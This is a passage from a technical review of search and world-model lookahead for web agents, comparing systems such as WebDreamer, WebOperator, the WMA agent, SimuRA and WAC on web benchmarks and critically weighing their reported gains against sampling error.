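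The scorer made at least as much difference. The agent solved 28.5 percent of the 200 tasks when GPT-4o scored each page once, 32.5 percent when five scores were averaged, and 37.0 percent when 20 were averaged. Koh and colleagues then replaced the scorer with the benchmark's success check, which never counts a failure as a success, and the agent solved 43.5 percent.

Searching real pages makes failures easier to trace, because they can come only from the proposed actions, the scorer or the limits on the search, and not from a wrong prediction. If we apply $p$, $c$ and $q$ to whole tasks, the last figure, 43.5 percent, is a rough estimate of coverage, the share of tasks on which the search reached a successful ending. The threshold for $q$ is then 0.245/0.435, or 0.56. With one verdict per page $q$ is 0.66, and with 20 it is 0.85, so both beat the reactive agent.

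Bad scoring accounts for only about 6.5 percentage points of the failure rate. On another 56.5 percent of tasks, the search never reached a successful ending. This split is approximate because the success check gives no credit for partial progress, so it can't guide the search towards promising pages. A scorer that was perfect at both recognizing success and guiding the search might have done better.

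The 12.5-point gain is a rough ceiling for simulated lookahead on these tasks. A world model that replaced the real pages in this search, with the same candidates, scorer and budget, would at best reproduce what the site shows, so we expect it to gain less.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search trusts its scores. If a page gets an undeserved low score, the search may never come back to it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) deals with this by giving a bonus to actions it has tried only a few times. At each page $s$ it follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

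$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of what the search has found so far by taking action $a$ on page $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the page, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and $w$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the search has visited a shop's home page eight times. It has clicked "Electronics" six times, with an average score of 0.6, and used the search box twice, with an average of 0.4. With $w = 1$, "Electronics" comes to 1.19 and the search box to 1.42, so it tries the search box next.

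When the agent reaches a new page during the search, it scores the page and uses the score to update the average scores of the actions that led there. Once the search budget runs out, the agent usually takes the action it tried most often during the search.

In board games, MCTS traditionally estimates a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. On the web, if the task is to buy a particular disk, random clicks would almost never buy it and might buy the wrong one, so web versions use a language model to score the page. Agent Q, a web agent, was trained on data collected with this kind of search.

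*ExACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods using GPT-4o on the three VisualWebArena sites and on GitLab, WebArena's code-hosting site. All the searches were limited to a width and depth of five. The last column gives token use relative to the reactive agent.

| Method | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | GitLab | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 1× |
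| Best-first | 33.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 13.8% | 3.0–5.4× |
| MCTS | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 19.9% | 5.7–9.5× |
| Reflective MCTS with debate | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 23.5% | 7.4–10.1× |

The reflective version adds a review after each task. The model looks at the actions it misjudged most, compares what it expected with what happened, and stores the lesson for similar pages in later tasks. It also adds a debate to scoring, in which the model argues both that a page is promising and that it isn't before a further model call makes the judgement. This agent solved 33.7 percent of the 910 VisualWebArena tasks, against 21.9 percent without search. Some of its lead over ordinary MCTS comes from learning between tasks, not from lookahead.

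Ordinary MCTS beat best-first search on three of the four sites, but it used nearly twice as many tokens, so the bonus for neglected actions may not explain its advantage. A closer comparison suggests that the bonus explains little of that advantage. *Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares MCTS with beam search, a simpler method that keeps only the best few branches, in the same WebArena setup. With GPT-5-mini, MCTS solved 45.8 percent of tasks and beam search 45.5 percent. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the reported average was 29.3 percent for both, although the results for individual sites imply about 31 percent for MCTS.

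Searching over short plans instead of single clicks helped much more. When each branch was a plan such as "Filter results by price", which the agent then carried out with several clicks, MCTS reached 55.3 percent with GPT-5-mini and 38.8 percent with Qwen. Plans tend to differ in meaningful ways, whereas random-looking variations of single clicks often lead nowhere. The results include no reactive agent with the same models, so we can't tell how much any of these searches improved on not searching.

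### Cheaper ways back

Resetting and replaying is slow, and it takes longer as the search goes deeper. Gu and colleagues later timed this kind of search against simulated lookahead and found simulation faster. Branch-and-Browse saves time by opening the nearest earlier page that has its own address and replaying only the actions after it. It also evaluates unexplored pages in the background and opens plain links in advance. These changes, together with a memory of what the agent has already tried on each page, cut the average time for a successful task to 12.4 minutes, from 20.8 with the method of Koh and colleagues. Background evaluation saved more time than the shorter replays.

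He and colleagues also report a 35.8 percent success rate on WebArena, compared with 19.2 percent for the older method with GPT-4o. But their agent solved 23.9 percent of the tasks without search, so search accounts for about 12 points of the 35.8 and other improvements for much of the rest.

An agent in a sandbox can go back without replaying its actions. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It goes back in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 14.2 seconds for copying files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes checkpoints for a running browser, including its memory, so that several rollouts can start from the same page. Its tests compare pages and task results before and after restoring, but they can't guarantee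 an identical state if the browser depends on outside services.

### Detecting actions that cannot be undone

Most of these systems assume that the agent can always go back. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent that drops this assumption and checks twice for irreversible actions.

Before acting, the agent uses simple rules to judge whether an action is risky. If the user is logged in, clicking a button or pressing Enter after filling in a field counts as risky. Clicking a link doesn't, and neither does clicking a button with a label such as "back", "search" or "refresh". The agent puts off risky actions while it has safe ones left to explore.

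After acting, the agent checks the browser's network traffic. GET requests normally only fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the agent finds a change, it discards every earlier page from the search and starts a new tree from the current one.

The second check confirmed only about 37 percent of the actions that the first had flagged. False alarms do fairly little harm because they only delay an action. A missed warning is worse because the agent has already made a purchase by the time it appears in the network traffic.

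To go back, WebOperator jumps to the nearest page that has its own address and stays the same after a refresh, then replays the remaining actions in a separate tab. Before each action, it checks that the relevant button or field and its surroundings still match the saved page. If they don't, it closes the tab and abandons that branch. The separate tab protects the agent's place on the site, but it shares the same login, so it doesn't protect against actions that change the server.

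With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, WebOperator solved 54.6 percent of WebArena tasks. That is nearly three times the 19.2 percent of Koh and colleagues, but the base agents differ greatly, and WebOperator's prompts include examples from runs that other researchers had collected on the same sites. A test on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite, adding one component at a time, gives a better idea of what the search contributes:

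| Agent | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reactive agent | 74 | 47.7% |
| With better and more varied candidate actions, no tree search | 85 | 54.8% |
| With simple tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| With checkpoints and handling of irreversible actions | 80 | 51.6% |
| With rules that favour safe actions and delay stopping | 91 | 58.7% |
| With replay in a separate tab | 93 | 60.0% |

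Simple tree search made the agent slightly worse. With the full search, the agent completed eight more tasks than the best agent without search, a smaller gain than the 11 tasks added earlier by better candidate actions. With only 155 tasks, differences this small could partly be chance, but they suggest that being able to go back isn't enough by itself.

WebOperator also differs from the older method in that it scores each action before executing it, by how far the action seems to advance a checklist of subgoals. In that respect it reranks actions, with the option of returning later, so its results are weaker evidence of the value of seeing consequences before choosing.

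### Live websites

*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested search on the live sites of Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B without extra training. No reset was available, so the software went back by reopening the address of an earlier page.

Best-first search did little for either model. Success rates were between 1.6 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with an agent that only moved forward, well within the variation between runs. The researchers' explanation is that a page on the right path often shows no sign of success yet, so the search leaves it for one that looks better. Letting the model decide when to go back, and how far, raised success rates by 2.3 to 6.2 points.

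The live sites may not be the only reason these results differ from the sandbox results, because the budgets differed too. Here every method had the same 16 steps in total. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the agent could visit up to 20 pages in each round of search, and those visits did not count toward its limit of five actions. Much of the benefit of search may come from those extra visits.

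Live sites also change between visits, so a saved sequence of clicks may lead somewhere else. WebOperator detects many of these changes, but on a site that changes constantly, its attempts to go back may always fail, leaving it able only to move forward like an ordinary agent. WebOperator solved 63.6 percent of 129 live WebVoyager tasks, compared with 48.8 percent for AgentOccam, which doesn't search. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

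Purchases and posts are a harder problem than changing pages. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a forum post fails the third condition if anyone has read it. Restoring even a complete backup may erase work that other people have done since.

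The sandbox checkpoints described above don't help here because they cover the agent's computer, not the shop's. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines local checkpoints with compensating actions on remote services. For example, when an agent changes a database through a supported connection, the system saves the old values so it can restore them. This works only if the service offers a way to reverse the change. A shop may let the agent cancel an order, but it may charge a fee or have already shipped the disk.

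Search that executes real actions can compare different routes to the checkout, but it can't place the order as a trial before choosing. For steps that can't be undone, Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, or a world model that simulates them.

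## Benchmark tests of simulated next pages with an unchanged policy

With a world model, an agent can consider what placing an order would lead to before placing it. Four systems have used this kind of simulated lookahead on web benchmarks without changing the policy's weights: WebDreamer, the WMA agent, SimuRA and WAC. The first two date from 2024, and their main policies were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. SimuRA appeared in 2025, but its developers ran almost all of its experiments in late 2024. Only WAC, from February 2026, uses newer models.

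Success rates have risen since then. WebDreamer completed 37 percent of a sample of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, while OpenWebRL-4B, a small trained agent, now completes 67 percent of that benchmark, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report. In the older experiments, the result that still matters is each agent's gain over the same policy without lookahead.

### How WebDreamer chooses an action

At each step, WebDreamer, the system from the disk example, gives GPT-4o a screenshot of the page, a numbered list of its elements and the previous action. It collects several responses from the model and keeps the most common proposed actions as candidates.

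Gu and colleagues then use a second prompt to remove candidates that are very unlikely to help, a step they call self-refinement. They added it because the number of sensible actions varies from page to page, so a fixed number of candidates will sometimes include useless ones. The prompt instructs the model to keep any action that might help later, but allows it to keep only one if that one is clearly best.

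GPT-4o then acts as the world model. For each remaining candidate, it describes in ordinary language what the action would change on the page, such as which elements would appear or disappear, without writing out the whole new page.

GPT-4o then scores each candidate action based on the task, the actions so far and the predicted change. It judges whether the change would complete the task and, if not, whether the agent is on the right track. These judgments give the three verdicts described earlier. The prompt includes a warning that the predictions may be wrong and that an implausible one probably means failure. The agent then executes the candidate with the highest average score.

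In one task, the user asks which two types of birds are on the front of a colourful shirt. One candidate action was to stop and answer, and the world model predicted that the answer would be "parrots and palm trees". Another was to click on the shirt, which the model predicted would open a page with larger images. Palm trees aren't birds, so the predicted answer was clearly wrong, and simulation led to the right choice of clicking on the shirt.

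### WebDreamer's gains on three benchmarks

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer at depth 1 on 233 VisualWebArena tasks that people had checked, 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live. It beat the reactive agent on all three. But these are small samples, and some of the difference could be luck. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two success rates and $n$ is the number of tasks, an approximate 95 percent interval for the gain is

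$$(r_2 - r_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)}{n}}$$

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive | WebDreamer | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 6.0 (−1.3 to 13.3) |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | 11.0 (−1.8 to 23.8) |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | 4.8 (−6.5 to 16.2) |
| All three | 437 | 20.1% | 27.0% | 6.9 (1.3 to 12.4) |

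None of the three gains is clearly different from zero by itself. But in total, WebDreamer solved 30 more tasks than the reactive agent, which chance would not easily explain. This is reasonable evidence that the whole procedure helped GPT-4o, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. The formula treats the two agents' results as independent, but both attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably give narrower intervals.

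The paper's April 2025 preprint gives the VisualWebArena result as 23.6 percent in the main comparison but 23.2 percent in the breakdown by site. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year, and OSUNLP's *WebDreamer* model card repeats the 23.6 percent figure. The two percentages correspond to 55 and 54 tasks, so the difference does not affect the findings here.

Real-execution search, using the method of Koh and colleagues, solved 26.2 percent of the same 233 tasks, or six more tasks than WebDreamer. The difference is in the expected direction but well within sampling error.

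### Prediction or just comparison?

Unlike a reactive agent, WebDreamer compares several candidate actions and predicts their consequences. To separate the effects of the two, Gu and colleagues removed the world model, leaving only the reranking of candidates. They ran this version on VisualWebArena's shopping site, and the success rates imply that there were 114 tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Tasks solved |
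|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 21.1% | 24 |
| Reranking | 22.8% | 26 |
| WebDreamer without self-refinement | 27.2% | 31 |
| WebDreamer | 29.8% | 34 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that simulation plays a crucial role, because reranking added only two tasks and the predictions added eight more. The direction of this result is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gain over reranking is 7.0 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 18.4. The main results also cover the shopping site, where they show the reactive agent solving 22 tasks and WebDreamer solving 30, compared with 24 and 34 in this test. If two sets of results for the same agent can differ by four tasks, a gap of eight isn't very convincing. The three tasks credited to self-refinement are even weaker evidence.

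Simulating more than one step ahead didn't improve WebDreamer's results. On the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, it solved 37 percent at depth 1 and 32 percent at both depth 2 and depth 3, against 26 percent for the reactive agent. To simulate a second step, WebDreamer has to generate an action for a page it has only predicted. Gu and colleagues found that it tended to generate actions that suited the task, even if the predicted page didn't offer them. A rollout that started with a bad click could therefore still appear to end well, so the scores distinguished less clearly between candidates.

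This problem lowers $q$, the selector's chance of picking a right candidate, by making all the candidates look good. It is different from the gradual build-up of prediction errors, which the researchers also mention. The drop is only five tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish that depth 2 is worse than depth 1, but it gives no reason to make the extra calls.

### Dreamer-7B and the quality of predictions

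Calling GPT-4o as a world model for every candidate action at every step is expensive, so Gu and colleagues trained a smaller one, Dreamer-7B, from the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. They wrote software that visited about 1.2 million web addresses, clicking, typing, hovering and selecting more or less at random. It saved screenshots before and after each action, and a larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, described what had changed. This produced 3.1 million examples, 84 percent of them clicks.

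Swapping one world model for another gives a useful test of how much the predictions matter.

| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | Total solved out of 437 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% | 91 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% | 99 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% | 111 |
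| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 118 |

With the untrained 7B model making the predictions, lookahead solved only three more tasks than the reactive agent and did slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-4o's predictions led to 27 more solved tasks than the untrained model's, a gain of 6.2 points with an interval from 0.6 to 11.8. This is stronger evidence than the shopping test that the content of the predictions matters. It doesn't show that good predictions are better than none, because bad predictions may have made the scorer less accurate than it would have been without any.

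Dreamer-7B came close to GPT-4o, but its lead of 20 tasks over the untrained model is within sampling error. The researchers then trained it further on 25,000 interactions from each VisualWebArena site, leaving out searches whose wording appeared in the test tasks. It then solved 54 of the 233 tasks, matching GPT-4o's total in the breakdown by site. It led GPT-4o by one task on the classifieds site and trailed by one on the forum.

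Gu and colleagues also built a direct test of world models. They marked the correct route through each of 44 Mind2Web tasks and collected 279 wrong actions at 141 points along these routes. A world model passed at a point if its predictions led the scorer to rate the correct action at least as high as every wrong one. GPT-4o and the untrained 7B model both passed at 80.9 percent of the points, and Dreamer-7B passed at 83.0 percent.

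As estimates of $q$, these percentages are probably too high, because ties counted as passes and a scorer with three verdicts will often produce ties. The test also failed to distinguish GPT-4o from a model whose predictions were nearly useless in practice. A stricter measure, the share of tasks passed at every point, did better. Its correlation with success on Mind2Web-Live was 0.85 across the models tested.

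### The WMA agent learns to predict changes

Gu and colleagues started from the idea that a large language model already knows enough about websites to predict how they behave. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) doubted this in *Web Agents with World Models* and tested it before building their own system, the world-model-augmented (WMA) agent.

The tests used correct actions collected for 100 WebArena instructions. In the first test, a model was given a page, the correct action and two possible next pages, and had to pick the real one. The other was a similar-looking page from elsewhere in the same run. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked correctly 54.75 percent of the time on average, far less often than people did. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 100 questions the models' score is barely distinguishable from that.

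In the second test, models had to find the correct action among ten candidates. GPT-4o chose correctly 53 percent of the time from the current page alone and 73 percent when it also saw the true outcome of each action. The correct action was always on the list, so these rates are values of $q$ in the earlier notation. The 20-point gain has an interval from 7 to 33 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. A simulator would have to predict these outcomes accurately to give the same benefit.

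Chae and colleagues concluded that the world model needed training. They had a language model invent 870 instructions for the WebArena sites, and GPT-4o-mini attempted each one several times. These attempts produced about 14,000 examples of a page, an action and the page that followed.

The next page's text outline averages about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), and most of it is usually unchanged, so predicting all of it would be wasteful. The researchers instead used software to match elements on the old and new pages by name, role and position, and to list what had been added, deleted or updated. A language model turned this list into a short description, which they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to predict. An accurate description can still fail to distinguish the outcomes of two candidate actions, a problem that *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* later addressed.

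At inference time, the policy proposes 20 actions and the software keeps the three most common. The world model describes the result of each, and a second trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which learned from recorded Mind2Web runs to estimate how far along a task the agent is, scores that result. Although the policy stayed frozen, the WMA agent benefited from training on WebArena's own sites, unlike the reactive agent it was compared with.

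### Where the WMA agent gained

On all 812 WebArena tasks, with at most five actions per task, the WMA agent raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8 to 16.6 percent. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the rate rose from 9.4 to 13.5 percent. The intervals for these gains are 0.4 to 7.2 points and 1.0 to 7.2 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain either gain. The reactive agent also sampled 20 actions and took the most common one, so the comparison is fairer than one against a single sample.

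With GPT-4o-mini, the gains were concentrated on two sites. The task counts in the table are those that fit the published percentages.

| Site | Tasks | Reactive | WMA agent | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 192 | 18.8% | 19.3% | 1 |
| Shop management | 182 | 8.2% | 11.5% | 6 |
| Forum | 114 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 3 |
| GitLab | 196 | 3.1% | 8.7% | 11 |
| Map | 112 | 11.6% | 22.3% | 12 |

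GitLab and the map account for 23 of the 33 extra tasks. Each of those two gains just exceeds sampling error, but neither would after a correction for testing five sites. Chae and colleagues suggest that shopping gained so little because its search results vary too much for the world model to learn. As in the disk example, a world model can't predict which products a new search will return.

The results on Mind2Web's saved pages are similar. Chae and colleagues added their world model to AWM, an agent that used GPT-3.5-Turbo. On new tasks from websites in the training data, the share of tasks with every step correct rose from 15.3 to 25.4 percent. It rose less on unfamiliar websites, from 6.2 to 8.5 percent, and in unfamiliar subject areas, from 9.5 to 10.1 percent. They describe this as strong generalization, but most of the benefit seems to depend on the site being in the training data.

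They also tested the system with parts removed one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini on a sample of 200 WebArena tasks: 50 from shopping, 50 from GitLab and 100 from the map.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full WMA agent | 22.0% | 44 |
| Scorer sees the action but no prediction | 18.0% | 36 |
| Untrained GPT-4o-mini as world model | 17.5% | 35 |
| World model trained to predict the full page | 14.5% | 29 |

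The agent solved eight more tasks with predictions than with reranking, the same gain as in WebDreamer's shopping test, but here out of 200. That is a gain of 4.0 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 11.8. Combining the two experiments gives 78 tasks solved with predictions and 62 without, a difference still within sampling error. The loss from predicting full pages is larger, at 7.5 points, and its interval only just reaches zero.

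The untrained world model, GPT-4o-mini, did no better than having no predictions. WebDreamer did benefit from an untrained world model, but it used the much stronger GPT-4o. Both studies found that a weak simulator adds little.

It is not known how a reactive agent did on these 200 tasks, but judging by the site results above, it would have solved about 11 percent of such a mix, and the full agent about 18 percent. The full agent solved 22 percent, so the sample was probably a bit easier than average. Even so, reranking solved 18 percent, which suggests that a good part of the WMA agent's advantage came from using a trained scorer to compare actions rather than from foresight.

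### What the predictions got wrong

Chae and colleagues measured how much of the real change the predictions captured. They split descriptions of 100 real outcomes into sentences and had GPT-4o check whether the corresponding prediction contained the information in each sentence. Their trained world model covered 43 percent of the sentences, while GPT-4o without that training covered 34 percent.

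In a manual check of 50 of the world model's wrong predictions, 42 percent contained invented content, such as products that the shop didn't sell. Another 26 percent misrepresented how web pages work. In one case, the agent typed a new search without deleting the old text from the box, and the world model still predicted the desired results. A further 24 percent were true but too vague to be useful, such as "various order-related functionalities". The remaining 8 percent had other faults, such as describing a page several steps ahead.

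These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often the world model was wrong. The errors also aren't equally harmful. Invented product names may not affect the agent's choice, but the search-box mistake makes an action that will fail look like one that will succeed.

More candidates seemed to help. In a separate test, the WMA agent's success rate with one, two, three and nine candidates was 7.1, 10.1, 17.1 and 20.5 percent, respectively. The researchers also tried searching three steps deep with three candidates and reached 19.6 percent. They used simulation only to choose between candidates and moved to the real page before planning the next step, because errors accumulated when they simulated everything. The result therefore doesn't show that the world model can plan three steps ahead by itself.

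### Running time

Simulation's clearest advantage over search that executes real actions is speed. Gu and colleagues measured the average number of executed actions and time per task on VisualWebArena for three agents, all using GPT-4o.

| Site | Reactive | WebDreamer | Real-execution search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 3.4 actions, 68 s | 4.1 actions, 184 s | 9.9 actions, 749 s |
| Forum | 5.1 actions, 84 s | 5.2 actions, 234 s | 13.6 actions, 972 s |
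| Shopping | 4.5 actions, 88 s | 4.5 actions, 179 s | 11.4 actions, 786 s |

Averaged over the 233 tasks, the reactive agent took about 1.4 minutes per task, WebDreamer 3.3 and search 13.8. The exact times depend on the models and servers of 2024, but simulation is generally faster than search because it needs no resets or replays.

The number of actions also matters because some actions on a live site cannot be undone. WebDreamer executed about as many actions as the reactive agent, while search executed more than twice as many.

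Chae and colleagues found a similar gap on WebArena. Their WMA agent took 140 seconds per task, and the search agent took 748 seconds on the tenth of the benchmark where they timed it. They also report that the search agent cost 6.8 times as much in fees for commercial models. They attribute the higher fees to the search agent's use of images, which the text-only WMA agent doesn't process, so simulation doesn't account for all of the saving. The fees also exclude the cost of running the WMA agent's own world model and scorer.

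### SimuRA simulates intentions instead of clicks

WebDreamer and the WMA agent simulate specific browser actions, while *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) simulates intentions in ordinary language, such as "explore the website". It summarizes the current page and adds the summary to a memory of earlier steps. The policy proposes 20 intentions, and the software groups those that mean the same thing. For each group, the world model predicts a summary of the next page, which a scorer rates up to 20 times. A separate actor module turns the chosen intention into a click or some typing. The depth is again 1.

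For comparison, Deng and colleagues used the same system but had it follow the first intention the policy proposed. They tested both versions on FlightQA, their own set of 90 questions about live flight searches. Each question asks for a flight that meets three to eight conditions. Because flights change constantly, a language model judged whether each answer matched what the agent had seen and met the conditions.

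Lookahead raised success from 14.4 to 32.2 percent, or from 13 to 29 of 90 questions. The gain of 17.8 points is large, with an interval from about 6 to 30 points. However, the 90 questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 15 starting questions, each extended five times with an extra condition.

The gain came from the agent answering more of the 90 questions, 35 with lookahead compared with only 15 without it. Most of the answers were correct in both cases (29 of 35 with lookahead and 13 of 15 without). Lookahead helped the agent finish largely by keeping it from getting stuck. The share of runs that ended because the agent had repeated the same action three times in a row fell from 44.4 to 18.9 percent.

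The paper's abstract instead highlights a rise from 0 to 32.2 percent compared with BrowsingAgent, an open-source agent. That increase combines the effects of lookahead and everything else in SimuRA. Errors in its actions made BrowsingAgent fail 93.3 percent of the time, compared with only 1.1 percent for SimuRA without lookahead.

On 100 questions from FanOutQA, which require facts from several web pages, lookahead raised the share of correct facts from 20.2 to 29.8 percent. Deng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.011, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the share of answers that matched exactly rose only from 3 to 4 percent. On 100 WebArena tasks, success rose from 19 to 23 percent, which is well within sampling error.

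Deng and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for SimuRA's published result on FanOutQA. They mention that its lookahead did worse there with newer versions, perhaps because those versions responded differently to the same prompts. A model update can therefore undo the gain from prompt-based lookahead, even if the new model is better overall. Deng and colleagues also didn't test reranking, so it isn't clear how much of SimuRA's gain came from predicting outcomes and how much from comparing 20 proposals.

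### Sending bad candidates back

All three systems have to choose a candidate from their list, even if every one looks bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called WAC that is meant to fix this.

WAC first checks whether the policy needs help. If so, the world model suggests what to do next, and the policy uses the suggestion when it proposes candidate actions. The world model then predicts the outcome of each candidate, and a scorer rates the candidate 0, 0.5 or 1, with an explanation. If at least one candidate reaches a set threshold, the agent executes the best one. If none does, the policy receives the explanations and proposes new actions, while the best of the old candidates stay on the list. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent takes the best action found.

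WAC adds candidates in response to specific criticism, so in principle it can raise the coverage $c$, which limits any system that only selects among candidates. But it does so only when the scorer correctly rates the current candidates as bad, so it still depends on accurate predictions and scores.

Shen and colleagues compared WAC with a reactive agent and with their own version of WebDreamer, using Qwen3-VL-Plus for all three. They tested the agents on the same 233-task version of VisualWebArena that Gu and colleagues used, and on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks.

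| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| WebDreamer | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| WAC | 24.5% | 16.0% |

WAC solved four more tasks than WebDreamer on each benchmark, and both differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also tested WAC's parts on 56 tasks from the classifieds site. The reactive agent solved 17, WebDreamer 18, WebDreamer with correction 19, and the full system 20. Each version solved only one more task than the one before it, which the researchers describe as a consistent improvement.

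A version of WAC that started with one candidate and relied on correction also solved 20 of the 56 tasks. If that result held on more tasks, correction could replace some of the sampling. Chae and colleagues had tried a similar method on WebArena's map tasks, having the policy revise its one proposal based on the predicted outcome. That raised success from 11.6 to 13.4 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for choosing between three candidates.

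The result for WebDreamer itself is more informative because another research group tested it on a newer policy. It added six solved tasks on Online-Mind2Web and none on VisualWebArena. The combined gain was 1.1 points (interval −3.4 to 5.7), whereas Gu and colleagues found a gain of 6.9 points (interval 1.3 to 12.4). The intervals overlap, so the studies don't contradict each other, but the newer one shows no sign of the original gain.

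The gain may depend on the policy. With another model, GLM-4.5V, the reactive agent solved 12 of the 56 classifieds tasks and WebDreamer solved 19. With GLM-4.6V on 63 forum tasks, the reactive agent solved 5 and WebDreamer solved 8. On the classifieds site, the policy that was weaker without lookahead gained more from it, as expected from the threshold $p/c$. But these samples are so small that even the gain of seven tasks is within sampling error.

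## Experiments that change one part of the lookahead procedure

The tests of WebDreamer and its successors mostly compared a whole lookahead system with a reactive agent, so they provide little evidence about which part produced the gain. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 replace only the world model or the scorer.

### What a useful prediction contains

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At every step, the policy proposed four actions, and a scorer rated the situation each would lead to. They changed only where the next situation came from, keeping the policy and scorer the same.

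| How the agent chose its action | Share of 274 games won |
|---|---|
| One sampled action | 54.4% |
| Most common of four actions | 56.9% |
| Scorer with an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Scorer with a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Scorer with the true next situation | 70.4% |
| Same, but without newly revealed objects | 59.1% |

The last row shows how much the scorer relied on new information. Opening a cabinet reveals what is inside, and deleting those objects from the true result removed most of the gain. The trained world model did better than the true result with these deletions, even though its predictions were exact for only 26 percent of results that revealed new objects, compared with 99.7 percent of those that followed from what the agent had already seen. A plausible guess about a cabinet's contents seems to help more than no guess. But the deletion may exaggerate this benefit,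 because a full cabinet with its contents removed looks like an empty one.

The scorer helped a lot, even though it ranked the better action first in only 57 percent of pairs whose two actions had different estimated chances of success. But it was right in 11 of the 12 pairs where one action succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none. Most of its mistakes therefore came where the choice mattered little, so average accuracy over all pairs can understate a scorer's value.

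The best format for a prediction is less clear. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared text descriptions, generated images and page code for phone agents. Page code reproduced familiar apps most faithfully, while text was more reliable in unfamiliar ones. The paper also found that many phone agents are so confident in their first choice that they keep proposing the same action, which leaves few alternatives to score.

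### Training a world model to tell outcomes apart

Suppose the agent is on the shop's home page, choosing between "Electronics" and "Office Products", and the world model predicts for both that "a page with sub-categories will open". Both predictions are correct, but they don't help the agent choose because they are the same.

Ordinary training data does little to prevent this. A recorded run shows only what happened after the one action taken on each page. *AnyGoal* (2026), which studies world models outside the web, points out that a model trained on such data can learn to ignore the action. If everyone in the recordings clicked "Electronics" on the home page, a model could predict the Electronics page for any click and still be right on every training example.

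*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* describes a way around both problems. The researchers took the decision points described earlier, where recorded runs branch from the same page, and turned them into 30,920 training pairs. Each pair contains the page $s^+$ that the action in question produced and a page $s^-$ that a different action produced from the same starting point. The world model writes a description $z$ of the expected result, and a judge $J$ has to match it to one of the two pages. The reward is

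$$R = \mathbf{1}\big[J(z, s^+, s^-) = s^+\big] + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

The first term is 1 if the judge picks the right page and 0 if it doesn't. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is a smaller reward for putting the answer in the required format. In the shop example, "a page with sub-categories will open" would score 1 on the first term about half the time, because the judge would have to guess, while "a page listing Computers & Accessories will open" would score 1 nearly every time.

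The judge isn't given the task, so a description can get a high reward without helping the scorer. For example, "the address will end in /electronics" identifies the right page perfectly but gives the scorer little information about whether the page leads to disks.

In one of the paper's examples, the action opens a menu for choosing where to post on WebArena's forum. The new model predicted that the menu would expand and list the forums. Dreamer-7B, the world model that Gu and colleagues trained, predicted that the post would be submitted, which is what a different button does. WebWorld-8B, a model trained to write out the whole next page, began copying the page from the top. WebWorld-8B's predictions averaged 413 tokens, compared with 92 for the new model.

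### The matching test

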